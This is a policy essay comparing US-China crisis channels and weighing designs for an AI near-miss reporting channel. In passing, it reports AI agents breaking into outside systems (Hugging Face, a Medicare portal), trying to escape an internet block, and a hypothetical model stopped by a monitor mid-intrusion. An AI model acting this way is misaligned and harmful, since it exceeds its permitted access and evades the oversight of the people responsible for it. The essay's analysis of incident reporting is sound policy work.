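On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance plane collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island. China did not notify the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). American officials had to make contact themselves to learn that the crew was safe. The American ambassador needed almost half a day to reach anyone at the Foreign Ministry, partly because it was a Sunday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* (2001).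 He later told The Wire China that the ministry was not taking the embassy's calls.

Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered too. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, the Asia specialist Michael Green says President George W. Bush tried and failed 12 times to reach Jiang, though Green does not say whether Bush used the hotline. Letters and meetings between diplomats settled the matter, and China released the crew after 11 days.

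The United States had warned China about near-misses before this collision. It formally protested against dangerous interceptions on 28 December 2000. On 24 January 2001 the fighter later involved in the collision flew within about 20 feet of another American plane. The Pentagon said the problem was confined to the area south of China and traced it to the naval air unit on Hainan, so Chinese commanders could have acted on the protest, but any steps they took did not prevent the collision.

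The Congressional Research Service describes a theory that the protest made China more defensive after the collision, because its leaders had known about the danger and needed to shift the blame. If that is right, a government may have reason to avoid receiving warnings as well as sending them. For example, a Chinese developer that had read Developer A's report about hidden internet routes could no longer claim it didn't know about them if its own model escaped through one.

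### The Defense Telephone Link

The two defence ministries agreed in February 2008, after years of talks, to set up their own phone line. Robert Gates, the US Defense Secretary, tested it that April by calling to congratulate his Chinese counterpart on a promotion, according to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008).

The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) normally requires 48 hours' notice for a call, but lets either side request one without notice in a crisis. The rules are therefore more flexible than Elmgren and Koh suggest when they write that the link requires 48 hours' notice. The request must be in writing and give the reason for the call and the names of both callers. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours and may refuse. A recipient could therefore follow the rules and still take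 a day to agree to talk, about as long as OpenAI's agents needed to reach the public internet in July 2026.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China cancelled several military dialogues in response. Elmgren and Koh say it never formally suspended the telephone link but left it dormant. In February 2023 the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his Chinese counterpart shortly afterwards, but nobody answered. Days later Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate committee that the Chinese military was still "not answering that call".

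Fortune (2023) reports that Chinese leaders suspect Americans want hotlines so they can talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. An AI notice could raise the same suspicion, because Washington would again be explaining that an apparent American attack was an accident, as Clinton tried to do in 1999.

### The maritime talks

Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, U.S. and Chinese officers meet, usually twice a year, to discuss safety at sea and in the air. These meetings are the closest the two militaries come to a regular exchange about near-misses. In 2024 the officers reviewed specific safety-related events from recent years, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. In November 2025 they discussed typical cases of encounters at sea, according to Xinhua's *China, US hold military maritime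 working group meeting* (2025). They met again in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026 and assessed how well both sides had followed agreed rules for such encounters, according to The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*.

Godek and Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) model their proposed AI dialogue on the agreement. They conclude that such talks can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

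The agreement has nevertheless failed during disputes. China refused to use it as the basis for talks about the 2001 collision and put its Foreign Ministry in charge instead. China suspended the meetings after Pelosi's visit, so the working group did not meet between December 2021, when U.S. Indo-Pacific Command held a virtual session with the Chinese military, and April 2024. The balloon crisis occurred during that gap. The talks resumed only after President Joe Biden secured Xi Jinping's consent in November 2023, but the two militaries could then return to a familiar format instead of negotiating a new one.

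Twice-yearly meetings are also too slow for emergencies. If a near-miss happened the week after a meeting, the officers might not discuss it for almost six months. The public statements do not describe the cases the officers reviewed, so outsiders can't tell whether either side ever admits its own mistakes or only complains about the other's.

### Near-misses in orbit

Satellites offer the closest parallel to AI near-miss reporting, because a close pass does no damage but shows that a collision was possible. On 3 December 2021 China complained to the United Nations about two Starlink satellites owned by the American company SpaceX. China's crewed space station had moved to avoid one on 1 July and the other on 21 October, according to the *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2021). The note cited a duty under the Outer Space Treaty to report dangers to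 astronauts "immediately". It came 155 days after the July approach and 43 days after the October one.

The United States took another 56 days to reply. It said that its Space Command had not found a significant probability of collision in either case, so no emergency notice was needed. If it had found one, it said, it would have warned "the designated Chinese point of contact" directly, as Breaking Defense (2022) reported.

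The two governments also disagreed about whether China had tried to contact the United States before complaining. A Chinese spokesman said officials had sent several e-mails and received no reply, while the United States said in its note that it knew of no such attempt, according to The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022). Both could be telling the truth if the e-mails reached the wrong inbox, as OpenAI's message to Services Australia did. A SpaceX vice president said the company gave the State Department information about close approaches but that he did not know what happened to it next.

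Public orbital data let outsiders check part of the story. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell used it to confirm both approaches and calculated that the October satellite would have passed within one kilometre of the station. NASA's guideline for the International Space Station is to look closely at any object expected to enter a 50 by 50 by 4 kilometre box around it. The remaining dispute was therefore mostly about what counts as dangerous. China's Foreign Ministry said the United States had no right to set the threshold by itself, according to *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses* (Zhao, 2022). Governments could have the same dispute over an AI near-miss even if they agreed on all the facts.

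In February 2022 China began publishing its space station's orbit every day so that others could avoid it. A larger change came in 2025. For years NASA had warned China of predicted close passes, asking it to keep its satellite on course while NASA moved its own. China often didn't reply, and once it moved its satellite anyway. On 2 October 2025 Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney that China's space agency had just sent NASA such a warning for the first time, offering to move its own satellite and recommending that NASA's hold still, according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*.

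The evidence for this contact would be stronger if China had confirmed it, because both published accounts rely on Drew's remarks. The contact also didn't lead everyone to coordinate. That December, a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite. SpaceX said that, as far as it knew, nobody had coordinated with operators of satellites already in orbit, according to *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*. Companies often don't know whom to call. Amazon estimated that about 1,500 working satellites pass through the orbits it plans to use, and it had contact details for the operators of only half of them.

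### Why is it easier to share what both sides can see?

A warning about a satellite reveals very little, because the rival can track the satellite with its own radars and telescopes. In the earlier calculation for a single near-miss, the sender lost 3 by reporting and gained 2.2. For a satellite, the sender loses only the 1 from political embarrassment. The chance that the rival discovers a hidden near-miss also rises from 0.3 to nearly 1, which raises the gain from reporting to about 5.

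The recipient can also check the warning before acting on it, so it needs little trust in the sender. But it can't see what the other side will do next. China's 2021 note complained that one Starlink satellite was manoeuvring continuously and that its planned manoeuvres were unknown. If both operators dodge, they may steer into each other, so each needs the other's plan, which gives rivals a reason to talk. Developer A mostly lacks that reason, because it can stop its own model without China's help.

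China's interests had probably also changed by 2025. It was launching large groups of satellites and so had more to lose from collisions. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* notes that China had also become better at tracking objects in orbit.

An AI near-miss can resemble either situation. An attempted break-in that leaves traces on a Chinese computer is partly visible to both sides, so Washington reveals less by reporting it. If a monitor stops the model inside Developer A's own network, the only record of what happened is in Developer A's logs.

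### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The talks drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

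The two teams had different jobs. A technical expert can compare ways of testing a model but has no authority to discuss the trade restrictions that a diplomat might complain about. The diplomat, in turn, may be unable to say how a Chinese laboratory monitors its models. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both countries send senior officials and technical experts together. Their account is American, and Chinese participants might describe the meeting differently. It does not mention either side telling the other about an actual AI failure.

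### Which features went with use, and which with silence?

| Case | Did they use the line? | How fast? | What did they say? | What did a quarrel do to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1999 | No | The presidents spoke after about a week | Regret, and a promise to investigate | Jiang refused earlier calls |
| Hotline, 2001 | No successful call known | Almost half a day to reach the Foreign Ministry | Demands for the crew and for an apology | Diplomats settled it by other means |
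| Defense Telephone Link, 2022 and 2023 | No | No contact | Nothing | China left it dormant |
| Maritime Agreement | Yes, in calm periods | Up to months after an event | Reviews of past encounters | Stopped for over two years, then resumed |
| UN notes, 2021–22 | Yes | 43 and 155 days, then 56 for the reply | A complaint and a denial | The notes were part of the quarrel |
| China's message to NASA, 2025 | Yes | Before the satellites passed | Which satellite would move | Unknown |
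| Geneva, 2024 | Yes, once | Not meant for emergencies | AI risks, then politics and trade | Disputes took over the agenda |

The two sides were most likely to communicate when specialists were dealing with a routine, narrowly defined danger to both. China's notice to American investigators on the day flight 5735 crashed also fits this pattern. China most often stayed silent when a president or defence minister called about an event it considered an American offence. Refusing to talk was a way to show anger, and answering might have looked like accepting the American explanation.

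The form of the message may matter too. Beijing can block a phone call by not answering, but NASA told China in writing which satellite would move, even when nobody replied. A written AI notice could work the same way if someone was monitoring the inbox.

These cases are too few to show why the satellite messages got through and some calls did not. The messages were technical, routine and written, and they concerned something both sides could see. Any of these features could be the reason. The calls that failed came after deaths or disputes over sovereignty, and a better telephone system might not have helped.

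The four crises of 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023 show that the telephone lines are unreliable. If China had an even chance of using a line in each crisis, it would stay silent in all four only about 6% of the time. But if the chance were one in three, it would do so about 20% of the time, so the record can't rule out a line that sometimes works. The crises were also not independent, since the quarrel over Taiwan was still affecting military contacts when the balloon appeared.

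Most of the evidence of Chinese silence comes from Americans, who have less reason to publicize Chinese messages that their own government ignored. American law also restricts NASA's contacts with Chinese state bodies, so China is not solely responsible for the poor communication about space. Quiet warnings that prevented accidents may still be secret, whereas unanswered calls during a crisis make the news.

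## Could a near-miss channel between the United States and China work?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents, but it does not yet cover near-misses. Neither government has published a threshold, a contact point or a form for it. To exchange reports of near-misses, they would have to widen this channel or build a second one.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

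During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Private contacts had helped prepare for this. In *Ahead of Beijing*, the American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe visiting Shanghai and Beijing in April, where they discussed the risk of AI systems becoming too capable for people to oversee reliably. They came home convinced there was a basis for structured talks.

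The September agreement came out of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent lead both the two countries' economic talks and the AI dialogue, and they had held a first session of the dialogue by 28 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Each government then published its own text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses Trump's term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text announces "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese text refers to a channel for "AI incidents". The next exchange was due "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one. Both texts describe an agreement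 to establish the channel, so it was not yet running. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such warnings would be harder for a government to send than complaints, because it would have to report its own side's failure. Public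 statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account calls for keeping AI under human control but does not mention limits on military systems. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

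If both governments confirmed the military understanding, it would be a red line, and an AI system that almost started an operation by itself would be a near-miss. But the understanding would not have covered the incident in the spring when American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship, because although a chatbot supplied the false intelligence, people passed it on and prepared the boarding.

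None of the accounts cited here reports a separate round of the AI dialogue by the end of November, though the two sides may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. The two militaries did hold their maritime safety meetings in Shanghai during the summit week and set an agenda for 2027, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A working group on agriculture also met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have tariff issues to settle.

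### What could a lawful notice contain?

American export controls cover technical information as well as goods. A company may need a licence to send a foreign government unpublished information needed to develop or produce a controlled item, but publicly available information is generally exempt. A developer could therefore send Beijing a lesson it had already published, but would need legal advice before sending details of an unreleased model.

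The government can extend such controls quickly. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the government ordered limits on foreign access to both Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. As they describe it, the order limited access to the models, which a short warning would not provide. But a company lawyer who had seen a product withdrawn three days after its release would probably still advise against sending Beijing anything borderline.

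Three sets of Chinese rules matter most:

- The state secrets law, revised in 2024, can cover scientific and technical matters. Sending a secret abroad without permission is a crime.
- The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Sending what the authorities class as "important data" abroad requires a security assessment.
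- Rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, give the maker of a product two days to report a flaw in it to the industry ministry. They also forbid anyone to give an unpublished flaw to a foreign organization other than the product's maker.

Under the last of these, if a Chinese model broke into a computer through an unknown flaw in American software, the Chinese developer could tell the American company that makes the software but not OpenAI, even if OpenAI's test environments had the same flaw.

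These laws restrict companies much more than governments, since a government can license, declassify or approve its own messages. A channel between governments would therefore be legally easier to set up than one between developers. Before the September talks, Reuters reported that Washington had floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Chinese companies could hardly share that information without a change in the rules, or at least a standing exemption.

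For governments, the main problem with these laws is delay. If a notice needs a secrecy review in Beijing or a licensing decision in Washington, it may arrive after the recipient has found the intrusion. Officials could avoid this by approving a form in advance, so that staff need only fill it in.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* suggests five items for such a form: a model card, the nature of the failure, whether it is contained, its impact and the planned follow-up. The last four fit on a few lines. The model card, which summarises what a model is and how well it performs, is the item most likely to need a licence. For Developer A's unreleased model, it would also reveal the most.

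A lawful notice could instead contain:

- the time of the event and the computer the model entered or tried to enter
- a statement that nobody instructed the model to do this, if the logs support it
- whether the sender has shut the model down
- what the recipient should check, in general terms
- an address for replies.

The sender would keep the logs and tell the software's maker about any flaw that still needed a repair.

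### Which events should trigger a notice?

Suggestions so far differ considerably on when one government should warn the other. The third column of the table is based on a hypothetical case in which the Australian Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent broke into was Chinese. The last two columns are judgements.

| Source | Trigger | A Chinese "Medicare" breach | Developer A's near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
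| Elmgren and Koh | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent large-scale response | Outside | Outside |
| Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in VOA | Serious physical or economic harm | Outside | Outside |
| Paul Triolo, in VOA | An AI agent gains unauthorized access to websites in either country | Inside | Outside |
| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or critical infrastructure disrupted for over an hour | Probably outside | Outside |

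The numerical trigger is useful because two officials would usually agree on whether an event met it. But $200,000 is less than half of what OpenAI was spending each day in October to review its records, so fairly ordinary business losses would qualify. The proposal also counts its 48-hour deadline from the incident, not from its discovery. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the deadline would have passed a week before the company knew about the break-in.

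Developer A's near-miss meets none of the four triggers. That is mostly right for an emergency line, since a blocked attempt rarely needs an urgent response. Near-misses therefore need another route, and people who have written about these talks disagree mainly about how ambitious that route should be.

### Exchange, notification or negotiation?

Elmgren and Koh of IAPS proposed a voluntary channel without enforceable commitments. It would carry technical facts about malfunctions, misuse and theft by criminals, but no accusations against either state. They would put it in civilian agencies, because disputes disrupt military contacts first, and keep it working with routine messages between emergencies. They suggest the State Department for the American side, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the major American developers before release.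 The Chinese side would be the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator.

The governments chose trade officials instead. Bessent and He talk often and can reach their presidents quickly, which would be very useful in an emergency, but a quarrel over chips or tariffs could now also interrupt AI warnings. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips, and China threatened countermeasures the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

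Godek and Elmgren propose a later dialogue with four functions: agreeing on definitions, routinely sharing information about risks and incidents, setting up notification procedures, and reviewing incidents together afterwards. Near-misses would fit into the routine sharing. This dialogue would be more useful in Developer A's case than the original channel, but it would also require more meetings and more trust.

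MacCarthy and Schonander want an exchange in which neither side bargains. American and Chinese specialists would describe how they test models and limit risks, and each government would adopt whatever it found useful. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither side made conditional on the other's compliance. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, has much the same form. An exchange without conditions is harder to use as leverage, but it may not produce many near-miss reports. In the earlier calculation, a sender lost as much as it gained from a safer rival, even when its report was general and only a closed group read it. A government that expects nothing in return will therefore share only what it loses almost nothing by disclosing.

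Others want broader arrangements. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, as seeking agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on America's. Triolo hoped for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both aims too ambitious for now. McGuire seems to have moved closer to their view. According to VOA, he said after the September summit that its limited results may be near the most the relationship can accommodate.

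The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that both countries publish their research on controlling AI models, and that American officials start by briefing their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face break-in. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that Americans honestly showing what they are observing is "a huge way to influence China."

### Doubts in both countries

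Bessent, who runs the American side of the dialogue, is also one of its sceptics. In early September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). His support for an alert channel suggests that he didn't mean this literally. An official who did would consider losing the race as bad as any accident, and would send a near-miss report only if it gave nothing away.

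Chinese commentators doubted American motives from the start. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and other commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and they predicted tighter controls on China whatever happened. Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that set two conditions: the talks should separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and Washington should first prove that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies" (translated by Geopolitechs, quoted by the Center for American Progress).

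The first condition is reasonable, but near-misses are hard to sort in this way. Developer A's blocked intrusion is both a security threat to the owner of the outside computer and evidence of how good Developer A's model is. The second condition is already partly met, because several American states are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

Some Chinese experts are more hopeful. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) said in May that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising". After Shenzhen, Cui Fan of the University of International Business and Economics said the United States seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). That is a fair description of American policy, and China could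 accept the arrangement if the warnings were useful enough. But Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly ended up in China. She added that China sees an internal fight in the United States and that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". A named office with a permanent address would partly solve the problem of whom to contact, even if the fight continued.

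The two sides also fear different accidents. The Center for American Progress thinks China's leaders probably worry most about an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors. Bessent talks about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Each government therefore has a strong interest in receiving the other's notices but less interest in sending its own. Elmgren and Koh point out that China has sought concessions for joining earlier arrangements, and think it would be less likely to ask for them if both sides saw the risks as roughly equal.

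### Three designs

A near-miss channel could take one or more of three forms. In the first, each government sends an emergency notice when an AI system on its side affects the other country. In the second, the two governments meet twice a year to exchange lessons from near-misses, with company and model names removed. In the third, specialists from both countries study cases that are already public. The ratings below are judgements.

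| | Emergency notices | Exchange of near-miss lessons | Joint study of published cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information leaked | Little: that an event happened, when and where | Moderate: a series of lessons shows what models attempt and where defences fail | Very little, apart from what specialists let slip |
| Safety gained | High in a crisis, little otherwise | Highest, if the lessons are honest and specific | Moderate: better explanations, but late |
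| Dependence on domestic reporting | High | Very high: somebody must collect events that did no harm | None |
| Resistance to misuse | Low, unless the notice contains something the recipient can check | Moderate: the recipient can test a lesson but can't see what the sender left out | High: everyone starts from the same account |

To see where each design fails, suppose that a Chinese company, Developer B, has a near-miss like Developer A's. Each company's monitor stops a model from breaking into an outside computer. Developer A's model was targeting a computer in China, and Developer B's was targeting one in the United States.

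### An emergency notice from each side

No American law requires Developer A to report the attempt, but suppose it tells CAISI anyway. CAISI passes the report to the Treasury, where an official must decide whether a blocked intrusion is a "serious incident". It meets none of the triggers in the earlier table, so no notice goes to China. Washington would send one only if the two governments added a rule for failed attempts that touched a computer in the other country and might have left traces. That rule would be narrow enough to limit the number of notices, but would cover the near-misses that the other side is most likely to mistake for an attack.

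Developer B has no clear duty to report either. If it tells the Cyberspace Administration, the report must pass a secrecy review and then reach He's office. Beijing would then have to decide whether to send a notice to Bessent, whose department administers American sanctions and who has already suggested using them against Chinese developers. Developer B would in effect be reporting itself to the agency that could punish it. The same arrangement kept American pilots quiet until NASA took over their reports. Beijing would be more likely to send the notice if CAISI received it and Washington promised not to use it as evidence.

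### An exchange of lessons

A twice-yearly exchange gives Developer A time to close the hidden internet route and agree on the wording with CAISI. The lesson could be the general version of Developer A's report, which covers only the type of task, the cause and the remedy. If CAISI first got the export-control question settled for this type of lesson, the law would not stop it from being shared.

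The channel's weak point comes earlier, when Developer A decides whether to tell CAISI about a near-miss. CAISI can't pass on what it never hears about, and Developer A has little to gain by telling it. The United States would need a domestic system that collected near-misses, protected the companies that reported them and sent only approved wording abroad. The exchange would also be useful only for lessons that a company would tell a few foreign specialists but not its customers, because Chinese officials can already read anything Developer A is willing to publish.

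Developer B would face a similar gap. The Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments before a model's release, but these may not reveal what happened during development. Chinese officials would also have to remove any unpublished software flaw from what they share. But Chinese institutes already have practice publishing anonymized test results, and Beijing could give one of them standing permission to share certain types of lessons instead of reviewing each one separately.

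Neither government could tell whether the other was holding back its best lessons, but each could limit its losses by exchanging a few at a time. If each side handed over ten lessons at once and one side's were worthless, the other would have given away ten and learned nothing. If they exchanged two each in five rounds, that side could stop after giving away only two.

### A joint study

A joint study could include Developer A's near-miss only after the company had described it in public, so this design would never reveal an unknown danger. But the study could begin with a real near-miss. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face describes the agent that tried and failed on 8 May to get around a block on internet access. American specialists could explain what the monitor detected and why nobody outside the company heard about it, and Chinese specialists could say whether their own test environments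 would have stopped the agent. Discussing a case is a good way to explain the reason for a safety rule, which Chernobyl's operators did not have.

Developer B has probably told no one except, perhaps, its regulator, so there would be no public account from it to study. At first nearly all the cases would be American, and a senator could fairly ask what the United States was getting in return. It would learn how Chinese laboratories test for the same failures, and it would give away very little, since the American accounts are already public. Chinese specialists could also reproduce a failure on one of their open models, which Americans could download to check the result. A fuller exchange would need at least one Chinese developer to publish an account as detailed as OpenAI's.

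The joint study is the only one of the three designs that could start without new rules. Emergency notices need an agreed trigger and a staffed contact point, which the two governments could arrange in months if they wanted to. The exchange of lessons would do most to prevent accidents, but it depends on domestic reporting that neither country has. Triolo thinks domestic reporting has to come first. Elmgren and Koh would start on the channel now, because both the channel and domestic reporting will take years to mature and AI is advancing quickly. Their case is stronger for definitions and forms, which would take very little effort to agree on, than for the exchange itself, because the two countries would have few lessons to share without domestic reporting.

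### False and tactical reports

A government could use an emergency notice as an alibi for a deliberate attack. It could misuse the other designs by exaggerating a danger to slow its rival down. For example, Developer A could report that a promising training method had nearly caused a disaster, hoping that Developer B would abandon it.

The recipient's best defence is to test the reported lesson. Suppose a test costs $20,000 and a genuine lesson would save the recipient $500,000 on average. Testing is worthwhile if the chance that the lesson is genuine exceeds 4%, so even a fairly suspicious recipient should do it. These figures are invented, but checking a test environment is usually much cheaper than a serious accident. This defence fails if the lesson is too vague to test, or if testing it requires building the dangerous model.

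A sender could also bury a serious warning among dozens of trivial ones and later claim to have disclosed it. The two sides could prevent this by ranking notices by urgency and reviewing them together once a year. A third trick is to send a minor notice to see how fast the rival reacts and which agency replies. The sender would learn very little if the rival always sent a standard acknowledgement after a fixed time from the same address.

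The harder problem is that a government may use the channel as leverage and stop answering when it is angry, as China has done with the military telephone link. This could happen soon, because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. The tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects relations to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress meets that month. The two governments could agree beforehand that technical staff will keep sending and acknowledging notices while ministers are not speaking. Either government could easily break that promise, but it would then stop receiving warnings too.
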